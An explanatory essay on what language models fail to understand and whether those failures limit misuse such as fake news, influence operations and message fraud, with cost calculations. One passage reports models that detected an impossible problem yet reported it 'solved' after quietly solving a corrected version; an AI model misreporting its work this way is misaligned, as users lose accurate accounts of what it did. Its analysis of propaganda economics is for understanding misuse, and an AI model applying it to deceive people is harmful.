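# Limits of language model understanding and attention to misuse

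## What it means to say that a model lacks understanding, and what counts as misuse

A language model is a computer system trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Research on limits measures what models cannot do reliably and looks for the reasons. It produces limitation findings, which are published results in which a model fails at something people thought, or might have thought, it could do. Mitigation research looks for ways to measure, prevent or reduce harm from models, including deliberate harm, such as using a model to write fake news. Both kinds of research are relevant to whether we should worry less about people using language models to deceive if the models do not robustly understand language.

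In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions that differed only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Researchers call these minimal pairs, and a system must be sensitive to the one difference to get both questions right. Any city other than Madrid would have answered the second question. When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one between 37% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so commercial products have this fault too.

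The paper's finding that a model mishandles the word "not" is a reason to think it would be a poor propaganda tool only if writing convincing falsehoods draws on the ability the test measured. Readers may assume that it does, because a person who made the same mistakes would make a poor propagandist. The inference also relies on the phrase "does not understand", which people use for at least three different claims, and these give different grounds for predicting a model's output.

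### How a model produces text

In pretraining, developers have the model process an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Wrong predictions lead to small corrections in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further for narrower purposes, often on people's ratings of its answers. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) observed that pretraining alone produces good grammar, whereas skill at reasoning or social inference often needs fine-tuning. To write, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

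A probable statement can be false. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model whose training text includes "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". The model may assign a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", whether or not she has one. Fine-tuning can favour true answers, but the model still generates invented and accurate stories by the same process.

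### Text alone cannot supply meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the most sweeping of the three claims, that a system which learns only from text cannot learn meaning, even in principle. The paper defines form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning connects form with something outside language, the speaker's communicative intent, such as wanting a window open. It is a relation M ⊆ E × I, whose pairs (e, i) each match an expression e with an intent i that e can evoke. Understanding means recovering i from e. Expressions also have a standing meaning s that stays the same from one use to the next, which gives a second relation, C ⊆ E × S. Bender and Koller argue that because training text consists only of expressions, a system that gets nothing else has no signal from which to learn either relation, however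 much text it gets.

They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is superb at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer. Then it cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus sends the kind of praise B gave for similar wording, and A may well be content. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object.

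The part of the octopus thought experiment before the bear appears is the most relevant to misuse. The octopus deceives A as long as A does not have to act on its words. The deception works because A supplies the meaning, as people tend to do with any fluent message in their own language.

Bender and Koller expected that a sensitive enough test would reveal a text-only system's lack of understanding. They also granted that if translation programs trained only to predict text in each language ever matched programs trained on paired translations, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. So a system could fail to grasp meaning in their sense and still perform difficult language tasks. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, wrote more bluntly that the argument alone yields no predictions about tasks that take place entirely in language. Writing an article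 is such a task. The argument also does not apply to every system now called a language model, because Bender and Koller exempt systems that also learn from labelled examples or from images paired with text.

Others reject this definition of meaning. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) argues that most words get their meaning from their relations to other words, as "justice" does from "law", "fairness" and "crime", and that people accept a calculator's usefulness without asking what it understands by 1+2. Anyone concerned with propaganda can mostly leave this dispute open, because propaganda depends on what the words mean to readers, not to the model.

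### Grammar without the reasoning

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal linguistic competence is getting the form of a language right, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, or that "a beautiful five days in New York" is good English although "a days" is not. Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world. It draws on nonlinguistic abilities: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and working out what other people think and intend.

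In people, thought can survive the loss of language. Some patients with severe aphasia have lost nearly all their language but can still play chess and do arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues found roughly the reverse in the models of 2023 and early 2024, whose English grammar was near the human level but whose functional competence, the ability to use language in the world, was patchy. For example, models recognise the form of the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", yet when told that the syntax is better, they can fail to infer that the semantics is better too. The paper also names two fallacies, which are inferring good thought from good language and inferring bad language from bad thought. The reader of the negation study comes close to the second when they infer that a model with a weak grasp of "not" must write weak prose.

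*Large Language Models* (2023) compares this distinction with Bender and Koller's contrast between form and meaning. The two are similar, but the line falls in different places. Mahowald and colleagues count word meanings, and the way sentences combine them, as formal competence, which models largely have. Bender and Koller think a text-only system can never learn these. The functional gap is also a matter of degree, and further training can narrow it. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) attributed markedly better reasoning in recent models to intensive fine-tuning, but still saw a gap. Models have improved again since then. A claim that "models cannot reason" therefore means little without a specific model and task.

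It is less clear that the division exists inside the models. Hanna and colleagues traced the internal circuits that five models use for ten tasks. The circuits for different grammatical tasks had little in common, which counts against a single language module, although they performed one another's tasks better than they performed functional tasks. Some linguists also dispute that models have mastered even grammar. In *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) showed that ChatGPT caught an agreement error in one sentence, missed the same kind of error in another, and defended its judgment in a way no speaker would. These results are for the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and most of the failures were in judging sentences, whereas a propagandist needs a model to write them.

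### Right on average, but inconsistent

The most modest claim is that a model lacks robust understanding, which means getting the meaning right consistently, even when the wording, the order or some irrelevant context changes. A model can have a high average score without it. Mahowald and colleagues mention models that answer the same question differently when it is rephrased, or that make mistakes when an irrelevant remark separates a premise from a conclusion. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports dramatic differences in accuracy between negations written as a prefix and the same negations written with "not".

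A model can have an ability and still use it inconsistently. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six models with downloadable weights sentences to complete, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", where a typical wrong answer was "bird". The models preferred the right word over a wrong one in 92% to 97% of the plain sentences but in only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, which is about chance. Yet adding the negation moved the models' preference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, so they were processing "not". Later stages of the computation then made the word usually associated with "fly" more likely again. When Zhou and colleagues switched those stages off, accuracy on the negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%.

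Suppose someone asks a model for a false news story in which a town has closed its polling stations on the day of a vote. If Bender and Koller are right, the model does not understand what a polling station is, yet the story may still read exactly like the work of a local reporter. If the model lacks functional competence, the sentences will be fine, but the story may describe voters being turned away from a station before it has opened, or give a reason for the closure that explains nothing. If the problem is inconsistency, most drafts will be usable, but one will occasionally say that the stations have not closed. The person who ordered the story can find these last two kinds of fault by reading it before publication, but a lack of grounding may leave no trace in the text.

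### Misuse and honest error

Misuse is deliberate use of a model by a person to cause harm. Weidinger and colleagues, who sorted 21 risks from language models into six areas, call such cases malicious uses. They distinguish them from misinformation harms, which arise when a model gives false or misleading information to someone who wanted the truth. In one of their invented examples, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness and double vision, and the model blames a hangover when the symptoms call for emergency care. In another, a user asks for an article accusing the vice president of running a child pornography ring, and the model writes it. Both outputs are false, but only the second user intends harm. Weidinger and colleagues use "disinformation" for falsehoods created to mislead and "misinformation" for falsehoods without that intent.

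When a model causes harm through honest error, its limits are the source of the harm, so evidence of a limit is a direct warning. A more accurate model is not always safer, however. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it. With misuse, the harm comes from the model doing what its user asked, and a failure may spoil the user's plan. The same negation result can therefore be a reason for concern about medical advice, while it is disputed whether it is reassuring about propaganda.

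Fake news, a product of misuse that recurs in this debate, is a false report presented as journalism by someone who knows it is false and wants readers to take it for reporting. This includes reports published only for advertising money, because the deception is still deliberate. Writers often use the term more broadly. Weidinger and colleagues apply it to a blog post that a student produced with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, and that reached first place on the technology forum Hacker News. Most of its readers did not realize that GPT-3 had written it, which is a different deception from a false report of events.

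A convincing false argument offers reasons for a false conclusion and moves its intended readers towards believing it. Experimenters can measure how convincing it is by the average change in readers' stated belief compared with a control group. A convincing argument need not be valid. It can have a logical gap that any careful critic would find, and its premises can all be true. A false report needs plausible, consistent details, while a false argument must at least appear to reason from premises to a conclusion, so a given weakness in a model may undermine one but not the other.

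### Three possible answers

The reader of the negation study holds that misuse is a lower priority because models' understanding is limited. In this reader's view, convincing deception requires the abilities that the tests measure, so a model that fails them is a poor tool for deception, and money and research time should go first to the harm caused by its mistakes. If that is right, models that score better on comprehension should also be markedly more persuasive, and weak models should persuade hardly anyone.

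Another view is that limits on a model's understanding are irrelevant to misuse, because readers respond to fluent text that fits what they already half believe, and the person running the model can fix or discard any faulty output. If so, a model's persuasiveness should vary little with its scores on tests of understanding, and finding a limitation would be no reason to move effort away from mitigating misuse.

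The remaining possibility is that limits matter only for some kinds of misuse. Someone who publishes one false article a day can discard bad drafts, but a fraudster who leaves a model to correspond with a victim for weeks cannot, because each message goes out unreviewed and has to agree with all the earlier ones. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that most scams opened automatically and passed to a human once the victim replied, and they expected language models to automate more of the exchange. How much more would depend on the sort of consistency that research on limits examines. If so, researchers could not use a general verdict on whether models understand language to decide how high a priority misuse should be. They would have to ask, for each limitation found, which kinds of misuse require the ability that failed.

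## The argument that misuse does not depend on understanding

Written out in full, the inference that the reader of the negation study makes has five steps:

1. Language models do not robustly understand language.
2. People can do serious harm by deceiving others with a model's text only if the model robustly understands language.
3. So, for now, people cannot do serious harm in this way (from 1 and 2).
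4. A harm that people cannot yet do deserves less money and research time than the harm that models' mistakes already cause.
5. So this kind of misuse is less urgent than models' mistakes (from 3 and 4).

Step 1 is well supported, at least for particular models and tasks, such as the negated questions that Yoon and colleagues used. Step 4 is reasonable, although defences take time to build, so a harm that becomes possible next year may need work now. Step 2 is the weak one. The evidence for step 1 doesn't support it, because a comprehension test records a model's answers, not whether anyone believed what the model wrote.

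Misuse involves a person as well as a model, and that person understands language. They choose the falsehood, know whom it should fool and can read the draft before anyone else does. So even if deception requires understanding, that understanding can come from the person rather than the model. Step 2 still sounds right because, until a few years ago, nearly every fluent article had an author who understood it.

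A defender of the inference could weaken step 2 to the claim that poor understanding makes a model less useful for deception. That is probably true, but the conclusion then follows only if the model becomes much less useful, which depends on how much its faults hinder the person using it.

Researchers who document the limits of models have themselves rejected step 2. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) describes live debates in which models changed some people's minds, while other models did badly at judging the transcripts. De Wynter and Yuan concluded that "successful argumentation does not need understanding" and warned that people could misuse a model equipped with rules for debating. Their earlier paper *I’d Like to Have an Argument, Please* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2024) found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could not reason reliably about arguments.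 It has no ethics statement and does not discuss misuse. Its limitations section warns that if a model cannot show that it recognises arguments, any argument it generates is "untrustworthy", but this would not deter someone who wants a bad argument that persuades people.

### What a false story needs

A false report that a town has closed its polling stations has to be fluent, and models' grammar is close to the human level. It also has to be plausible to residents, so it needs the right street names and an ordinary reason for the closure, such as a burst pipe. The propagandist can put those details in the request. If the campaign depends on repetition, it needs a large amount of text, which a model can produce cheaply. If a mistake would reveal that the report is false, somebody has to select and edit the drafts.

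The model does not have to understand the story, as long as readers do. The story does not have to be true, and the drafts can contradict one another, because readers see only the one that the propagandist publishes. That draft has to be consistent with itself, but an editor can remove any contradictions.

A false argument is harder to check than a false detail. An editor will notice a wrong street name more readily than a step that does not follow, and a careless editor may approve an argument that supports the other side. Still, a gap in the reasoning stops the argument from persuading its intended readers only if they notice it.

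Readers also supply some of the meaning they find in a text. Emily Bender, who had co-written the octopus argument a year earlier, returned to the subject in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper argues that people interpret a stranger's writing by forming a partial picture of the writer and of what they and the writer both know. They do this even when the text came from a language model and there is no writer to picture. The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a system that strings together forms of words according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning.

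Bender, Gebru and colleagues consider this mismatch dangerous because nobody may be accountable for the truth of a model's text. One risk they list is that "bad actors" will use models to produce large amounts of seemingly coherent text on any topic. They cite McGuffie and Newhouse, who had GPT-3 write as a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could fill a message board with such posts so that a newcomer felt surrounded by like-minded people, even if no single post was persuasive. McGuffie and Newhouse's examples are evidence that GPT-3 could write the posts, but they don't show that anyone would join the group because of them.

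Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, made a similar argument in Scientific American soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, in *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. He called models inherently unreliable, but argued that for propagandists this is "not an obstacle, but a virtue". He pointed to a style of Russian propaganda that a 2016 RAND report called the "Firehose of Falsehood". It aims to put out so much material that people no longer know what to trust, so it hardly matters if the stories contradict each other. Marcus also described a test by the researcher Shawn Oakley, who asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines in the style of disinformation. ChatGPT made up a study, supposedly from a leading medical journal, showing that the COVID-19 vaccine worked in only about 2 out of 100 people.

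The invented study would be useful to a propagandist, but false output is a problem for people who want correct answers. Marcus also gives the example of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, which temporarily banned answers from ChatGPT because too few of them were correct.

Contradictions may help a campaign that sets out to confuse people, but they do not help one that wants voters in a particular town to stay at home, so "virtue" is too strong as a general claim. Marcus also reasoned that models are easy to use for misinformation because they cannot check the truth of what they write. But a model that could check could also choose its falsehoods more carefully, and would invent fewer studies that a reader could look up and fail to find. So neither Marcus nor Bender, Gebru and colleagues give a reason to think that better understanding would make a model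 safer when a propagandist uses it. Their arguments do count against step 2, because the harms they describe do not require the model to understand anything. This is still true even though models now reason far better than the ChatGPT that Marcus was writing about.

### The cost of a usable text

If the propagandist can throw away bad drafts, a fault in the model costs them money. An invented example shows how much. Suppose a model produces a draft for $0.01, a person checks it for $0.50, and paying someone to write the same text from scratch costs $5. If a share p of the drafts is usable, the propagandist has to pay for 1/p drafts on average to get one they can publish:

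cost per usable text = ($0.01 + $0.50) / p

If a quarter of the drafts are usable, each usable text costs $2.04, less than half the price of a human-written one. The model stops saving money only when the cost per usable text reaches the human price of $5, which happens when the usable share falls to p = 0.51/5, or about 10%. A tool that fails nine times out of ten would therefore roughly break even here, though it would do very badly on any test of understanding.

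Suppose that 80% of a model's drafts would be usable if it handled "not" correctly, but its mistakes with the word ruin half of those. The usable share falls to 40%, and the cost of a usable text doubles from $0.64 to $1.28. For a propagandist, the model is still much cheaper than a human writer.

The result depends heavily on how quickly a person can check a draft. The example assumes that checking costs a tenth as much as writing. The table varies the cost of checking and holds the other two prices fixed.

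| Checking is faster than writing by | Cost of one check | Cost per usable text if 25% are usable | Usable share at which the model breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $0.50 | $2.04 | 10% |
| 6 times | $0.83 | $3.37 | 17% |
| 4 times | $1.25 | $5.04 | 25% |
| 2 times | $2.50 | $10.04 | 50% |

The best published estimate comes from Micah Musser of Georgetown University. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled the cost of short social media posts for an influence operation, a covert, organised attempt to change what a public believes or does. He used the same reasoning with more realistic figures. Let w be a writer's hourly wage, L the number of posts they write in an hour, α the number of times faster they can prompt a model and review a post than write one, and IC the cost of running the model for one post. Using the model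 is cheaper when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Since running the model costs very little compared with labour, this simplifies to p being greater than about 1/α. Musser took figures for wages and output from press reports and job advertisements, mainly for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran covert social media campaigns. Workers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote between 5 and 25 posts an hour. A human-written post cost $0.44 on average. The model's share of the cost was between $0.0006 and $0.024 per post.

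Musser had no data on how quickly propagandists check drafts, so he took a range from studies of programmers who use AI suggestions and let α vary from 2 to 10. The invented example above is at the favourable end of that range. Averaged over all his assumptions, using the model starts to save money when about 25% of its posts are usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the speed of checking. If 75% of posts were usable, an operation that published 10 million posts would save about $3 million, or roughly two thirds of what it would otherwise spend on writing.

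Even the models of the time probably did better than one usable draft in four. Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3 wrote 18 articles making the same claims as known pieces of propaganda. The researchers rejected only the two whose text did not bear on the claim. That is a low standard, and a working propagandist might reject more. Musser also cautions that a model may be reliable enough for posts but not for full-length articles, which would make generating fake news less cost-effective than he estimates.

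Musser's calculation also contradicts Marcus's statement that these systems reduce the cost of disinformation to zero. As long as a person checks each post, most of the cost is that person's time. Musser expects models to help foreign propagandists most, because models avoid the stilted phrasing and mistranslated idioms that have exposed past operations. But checking is harder for people who read the language poorly. A propagandist who relies on a model for fluent Portuguese may not notice when it writes the opposite of what was intended.

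There are better reasons than step 2 to be calm about misuse, and they would apply equally to a model that understood every word. Human-written posts were already cheap, so some commentators have doubted that models add much. An operation may also spend more on maintaining fake accounts than on writing, and it is disputed how much effect fake news has.

Step 2 also treats "the model" as if there were only one. Developers can reduce the usable share on purpose by training a model to refuse malicious requests. Musser found that this is useful mainly when propagandists have no rival model they can download and run themselves, or are reluctant to switch. The same must be true of an accidental fault, because a propagandist whose model cannot handle "not" can use another that does.

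### When nobody checks the text

This argument holds only if a person sees each text before it goes out. The reader of the negation study could best reply that the most worrying kinds of misuse involve no such person. For example, a fraudster might leave a model to correspond with a victim for weeks, or a campaign might use thousands of accounts that answer strangers within seconds.

Mistakes add up over a long exchange. In another invented example, each message has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that makes the victim suspicious. If mistakes are independent and any one of them ends the fraud, the chance of getting through 100 messages is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. A person who picks the best of several drafts gets something close to the best the model can do on that kind of task. In a long exchange that nobody supervises, success depends more on the worst the model does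 when it repeats the task or meets a slight variation.

The model's limits also give the propagandist a reason to keep paying someone to check its drafts. In the first example, a checked text cost $2.04 when a quarter of the drafts were usable, and an unchecked one would cost a cent. In 2023 Musser thought that most operators would not yet run a campaign without human review, because most campaigns depend on consistency and quality. His exception was a campaign meant only to distract, where the quality of each post doesn't matter. Some people did skip review, on purpose or through carelessness. He mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which revealed the source of their text.

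The reply is good, but it does not cover every unsupervised use. If 13% of the fraudster's correspondences survive 100 messages, and each message costs a cent, then a correspondence costs at most $1 and a successful one at most about $7.50. A fraudster with thousands of names can accept that. The fraudster is still discarding failures, but the failures are now victims who stopped replying rather than drafts. The debates in de Wynter and Yuan's 2025 paper suggest that live conversation does not always require much understanding either, although they lasted only about eleven turns.

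So the absence of a checker matters less than the consequences of a failure. A fraudster targeting a particular company's finance director has only one chance. Someone running a network of fake accounts may lose all of them if one is recognized as fake. The table sorts some common kinds of misuse by the consequences of a failure.

| Misuse | What happens when the model makes a mistake | How much the model's limits reduce the harm |
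|---|---|---|
| One fake news article, or one false argument | An editor fixes or discards the draft | Little, if the editor can see the mistake |
| A flood of posts meant to distract or confuse | Almost nothing | Hardly at all |
| Fake members of an extremist forum | One post looks odd among many | Little at first, more if each member has to stay in character for months |
| Fraud by message against thousands of people | One victim stops replying | Somewhat, by raising the cost of each success |
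| Fraud by message against one chosen person | The attempt fails and may alert the police | A good deal |
| A network of accounts that a model runs alone | Investigators may find the whole network | A good deal, for as long as the mistakes last |

The last row describes a job for an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account, without a person approving each step. If an agent sets up the accounts, chooses the targets, writes to them and answers their replies, an early misunderstanding can affect everything it does afterwards. As propagandists hand over more of their work to agents, more misuse depends on the consistency that tests of understanding measure.

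Agents could also check the drafts. If a second model reviewed each draft for another cent, a propagandist who could use only one draft in ten would pay $0.20 per usable text, compared with $5.10 when a person reviews them. This would work only if the second model caught the first one's mistakes, and two models that both mishandle "not" would miss the same errors.

Small gains in reliability matter much more when a model acts as an agent than when someone reads every draft. If the chance of a ruinous mistake falls from 2% per message to 0.1%, an editor would barely notice, but the chance of getting through 100 messages without one rises from 13% to 90%. A fraud that would probably fail with one version of a model could therefore probably succeed with the next, after an improvement that looks minor on a test of single answers.

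## Tests of what models understand

Several findings about the limitations of language models from 2021 and 2022 came from tests that looked for a kind of question a model gets wrong much of the time. Researchers run these tests more often than they measure mistakes as rare as one in a thousand, which few try to do. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of such findings, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) write that someone usually notices a glaring failure on a simple question first, and researchers then run a larger evaluation to see how general it is.

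A model can give a right answer for a bad reason, and the larger evaluation has to account for this. Minimal pairs, such as the plain and negated questions about capital cities, are the standard way to detect it.

### A minimal-pair test, step by step

*Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (Pandia, Cong and Ettinger, 2021) tested whether models understand words such as "so", "however" and "before", which show how two statements are related. Anyone writing an argument needs these words. The study covered eight versions of three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are small by current standards and fill in a blank in a text using the words on both sides of it.

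Pandia and colleagues began with 17,476 passages of ordinary text. They blanked out the connective in each and counted a model as correct if it gave the original word a higher probability than any of 65 alternatives. The models were right 42% to 66% of the time, compared with less than 2% for guessing. When BERT and RoBERTa were wrong, they very often chose "and", which fits almost anywhere. Where the right answer was a word like "therefore", accuracy was only 9% to 34%.

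The next tests used items in which a safe guess would not help. In one pair of items, Mr. Brown plans to shop for glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. The next sentence starts with a blank. In the first item, he then heads for the optician, so "therefore" fits. In the second, he heads for the shoe store, so "however" fits. Almost every other word is the same. To get both right, a model has to connect the urgency of the glasses with the shop he chooses.

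Pandia and colleagues adapted 30 such pairs from an experiment on human readers. A model got an item right if the connective it ranked highest from a short list was of the right kind. Random guessing would get 50% of items right, and both items right in 25% of pairs.

The smaller version of BERT got 73% of the "however" items right, 27% of the "therefore" items, and no complete pairs. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model gave the same kind of answer to both halves of every pair and so got one half right each time. Testing only the "however" items would have made the model look fairly competent. The largest ALBERT did best, with nine of the thirty pairs right (30%), where guessing would yield seven or eight.

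Pandia and colleagues used the same method to test implicature, which is what a sentence suggests without stating it. "Jane got into bed and brushed her teeth" suggests that she brushed them in bed, because people take "and" to mean "and then". Each test sentence joined two events with "and", then repeated them with a blank between them. If the repetition began with "which is to say", the right word was "before", because the writer was restating the suggested order. If it began with "in fact", the right word was "after", because the writer was correcting that order. Over 160 pairs of these sentences, the eight models got both sentences right between 2% and 20% of the time. One version of ALBERT got 98% of the restatements right but only 6% of the corrections, and it got both right in 4% of the pairs.

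These scores are below the 25% that guessing would earn, which suggests that the models mostly ignored the difference between the two items in each pair, not that they had learned the opposite of the truth. A system that always ignores the difference scores zero on pairs. The implicature result is less secure than the one about Mr. Brown because Pandia and colleagues took their standard of correctness from linguistic theory, not from people's answers to the same items, and because some of the sentences are clumsy enough that a human reader might have trouble with them too.

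### Scrambled words, distractors and bad instructions

Other researchers looked for shortcuts by damaging the text and checking whether the model's answer changed. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) used a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. RoBERTa-large was right on 90.6% of the items in MNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs. They then made 100 scrambled versions of each item, moving every word from its original place. A sentence about boats being close to bars and restaurants became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". RoBERTa-large labelled at least one scrambled version correctly for 98.7% of the items.

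That figure sounds worse than it is, because an example counts if the model labels any one of its 100 scrambled versions correctly. A random guesser choosing among three labels has a (2/3)^100 chance, or about 1 in 400 quadrillion, of being wrong on all 100, so it would score practically 100%. If the tries are independent, even a system that labelled only 5% of scrambles correctly would score over 99%. Sinha and colleagues note that the score approaches 100% as the number of scrambles grows.

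Their averages are better evidence. On items that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in normal word order, it also labelled 71% of the scrambles correctly. A system that ignored word order would have scored 100%, so RoBERTa relied heavily on the words alone, though not completely. Two experts who tried 200 scrambled items got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa scored 100% on those items, but only because Sinha and colleagues had picked ones it had labelled correctly, so the comparison overstates the model's advantage over people.

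Extra training removed much of the fault. After RoBERTa was trained to spread its probability evenly over the three labels when the words were scrambled, its best-of-100 score dropped from 98% to 33%, while its accuracy on normal sentences stayed the same.

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, added irrelevant text instead. They gave 22 models pairs of sentences such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly", and checked which animal made "can fly" more probable. To stop the models from relying on memorised phrases, Misra and colleagues introduced invented animals, as in "a wug is a robin, therefore a wug can fly". The models averaged 68.9% on these items, compared with 50% for guessing.

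The next version of the test adds a distractor, a second invented animal called a dax, which is a penguin. The model has to attribute flying to the wug and not to the dax. The average fell to 59.2% when the sentence about the penguin came before the one about the robin, and to 47.2%, no better than guessing, when it came between the robin and the conclusion. Larger models that write text from left to right did especially badly here. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, scored 26 points below chance because it tended to give the property to whichever animal came last. GPT-3 was also below chance on a smaller set of items.

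Misra and colleagues caution that they gave the models no instructions or worked examples, which might have helped, and that they did not test whether the same distraction affects people.

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, changed the instructions but not the sentences. The task was again to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but with only yes or no as answers. They wrote more than 30 instructions, some of which described the task properly. Others were misleading, such as a question about whether the text was sports news, or irrelevant, such as a remark about boiling fish flakes too long when making stock. Most of the models also received between 4 and 256 worked examples.

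A model that took the sports question literally would do badly at the real task, so a good score with a bad instruction suggests that the model isn't following what the instruction says. The models, even GPT-3, learned from examples just as fast with the irrelevant remark as with a proper instruction. Misleading instructions gave mixed results. Every model did better with proper instructions than with at least one of the two kinds of misleading ones, so the wording had some effect. Only T0++, the model with the broadest training in following instructions, scored differently across all the kinds of instruction, and only when it had no examples to learn from.

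Of these early findings, this one would have hindered misuse the most if it had lasted. A propagandist controls a model through instructions, so a model that ignores them is of little use for writing a particular lie. But the T0++ result already suggested that training could help, and developers of commercial products have since made training on instructions routine.

### What newer models get wrong

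Much of the evidence that Song and colleagues survey shows a lack of robustness rather than outright failure. GPT-3 mostly failed tests of whether a model can work out what another person believes. GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, solve many of the standard problems, but small changes to the wording can still lead them to wrong answers. Models also change their answers when someone reorders the options in a multiple-choice question or adds an irrelevant sentence to a word problem.

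The survey also reports failures that look more basic. One is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot infer that B is A. A model may also know two facts and fail to combine them. Either failure could make it harder for someone to produce a consistent story. The survey came out in February 2026, but most of the studies it covers tested models from 2023 to 2025, because analysis takes time.

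Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, applied the paired method to 14 models, many of them current. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each made up of a valid problem and a copy with one detail changed to make it physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the other figures imply that the left end lifts by 3.49 mm. A gauge reading agrees with this in the valid version, but in the impossible version the gauge shows the same end 2.84 mm lower than before. A model should solve the valid version and answer "cannot solve" to the impossible one.

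Three of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, rejected all 30 impossible problems. The older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Models that solved more valid problems did not always reject more impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems.

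Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, but in 11 of them it then solved a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved". If Yang and Wang had looked only at the reported status, they would have concluded that the models had missed the contradiction. They used AI raters and numerical checks to classify the replies, with no human check.

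When Yang and Wang replaced the answer option "cannot solve" with "flawed", and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems instead of 12, and Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 instead of 9. However, Opus 4.8 also solved fewer of the valid problems, 19 instead of 24. Results also varied when the prompts were identical. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in its first three runs, then 12 about a day later. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model in between or whether its results simply vary that much, but in either case a single run would have been a poor basis for judging what Opus 5 can do.

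### The best and the worst a model does

One accuracy figure cannot describe a model like that. It helps to separate the ceiling, the best a model can do on a kind of task, from the floor, the worst it does when it repeats the task or meets a slight variation. Suppose a model gets a task right with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which measures the ceiling. The chance that all k succeed is p^k, which measures the floor. With four tries, the two come apart quickly:

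| Right on one try | At least one of four right | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 89% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96% |

In practice, a model that fails a question once is more likely to fail it again. Because mistakes are not independent, the ceiling is lower and the floor is higher than these figures.

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. They scored 100% when one success among several tries was enough, but averaged 86% when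 they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Weaker models could do about as many of the tasks as stronger ones, but much less reliably. In a comparison of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, every model scored at least 98.5% when a single success was enough, but scores for consistent success ranged from 92.4% down to 18.6%.

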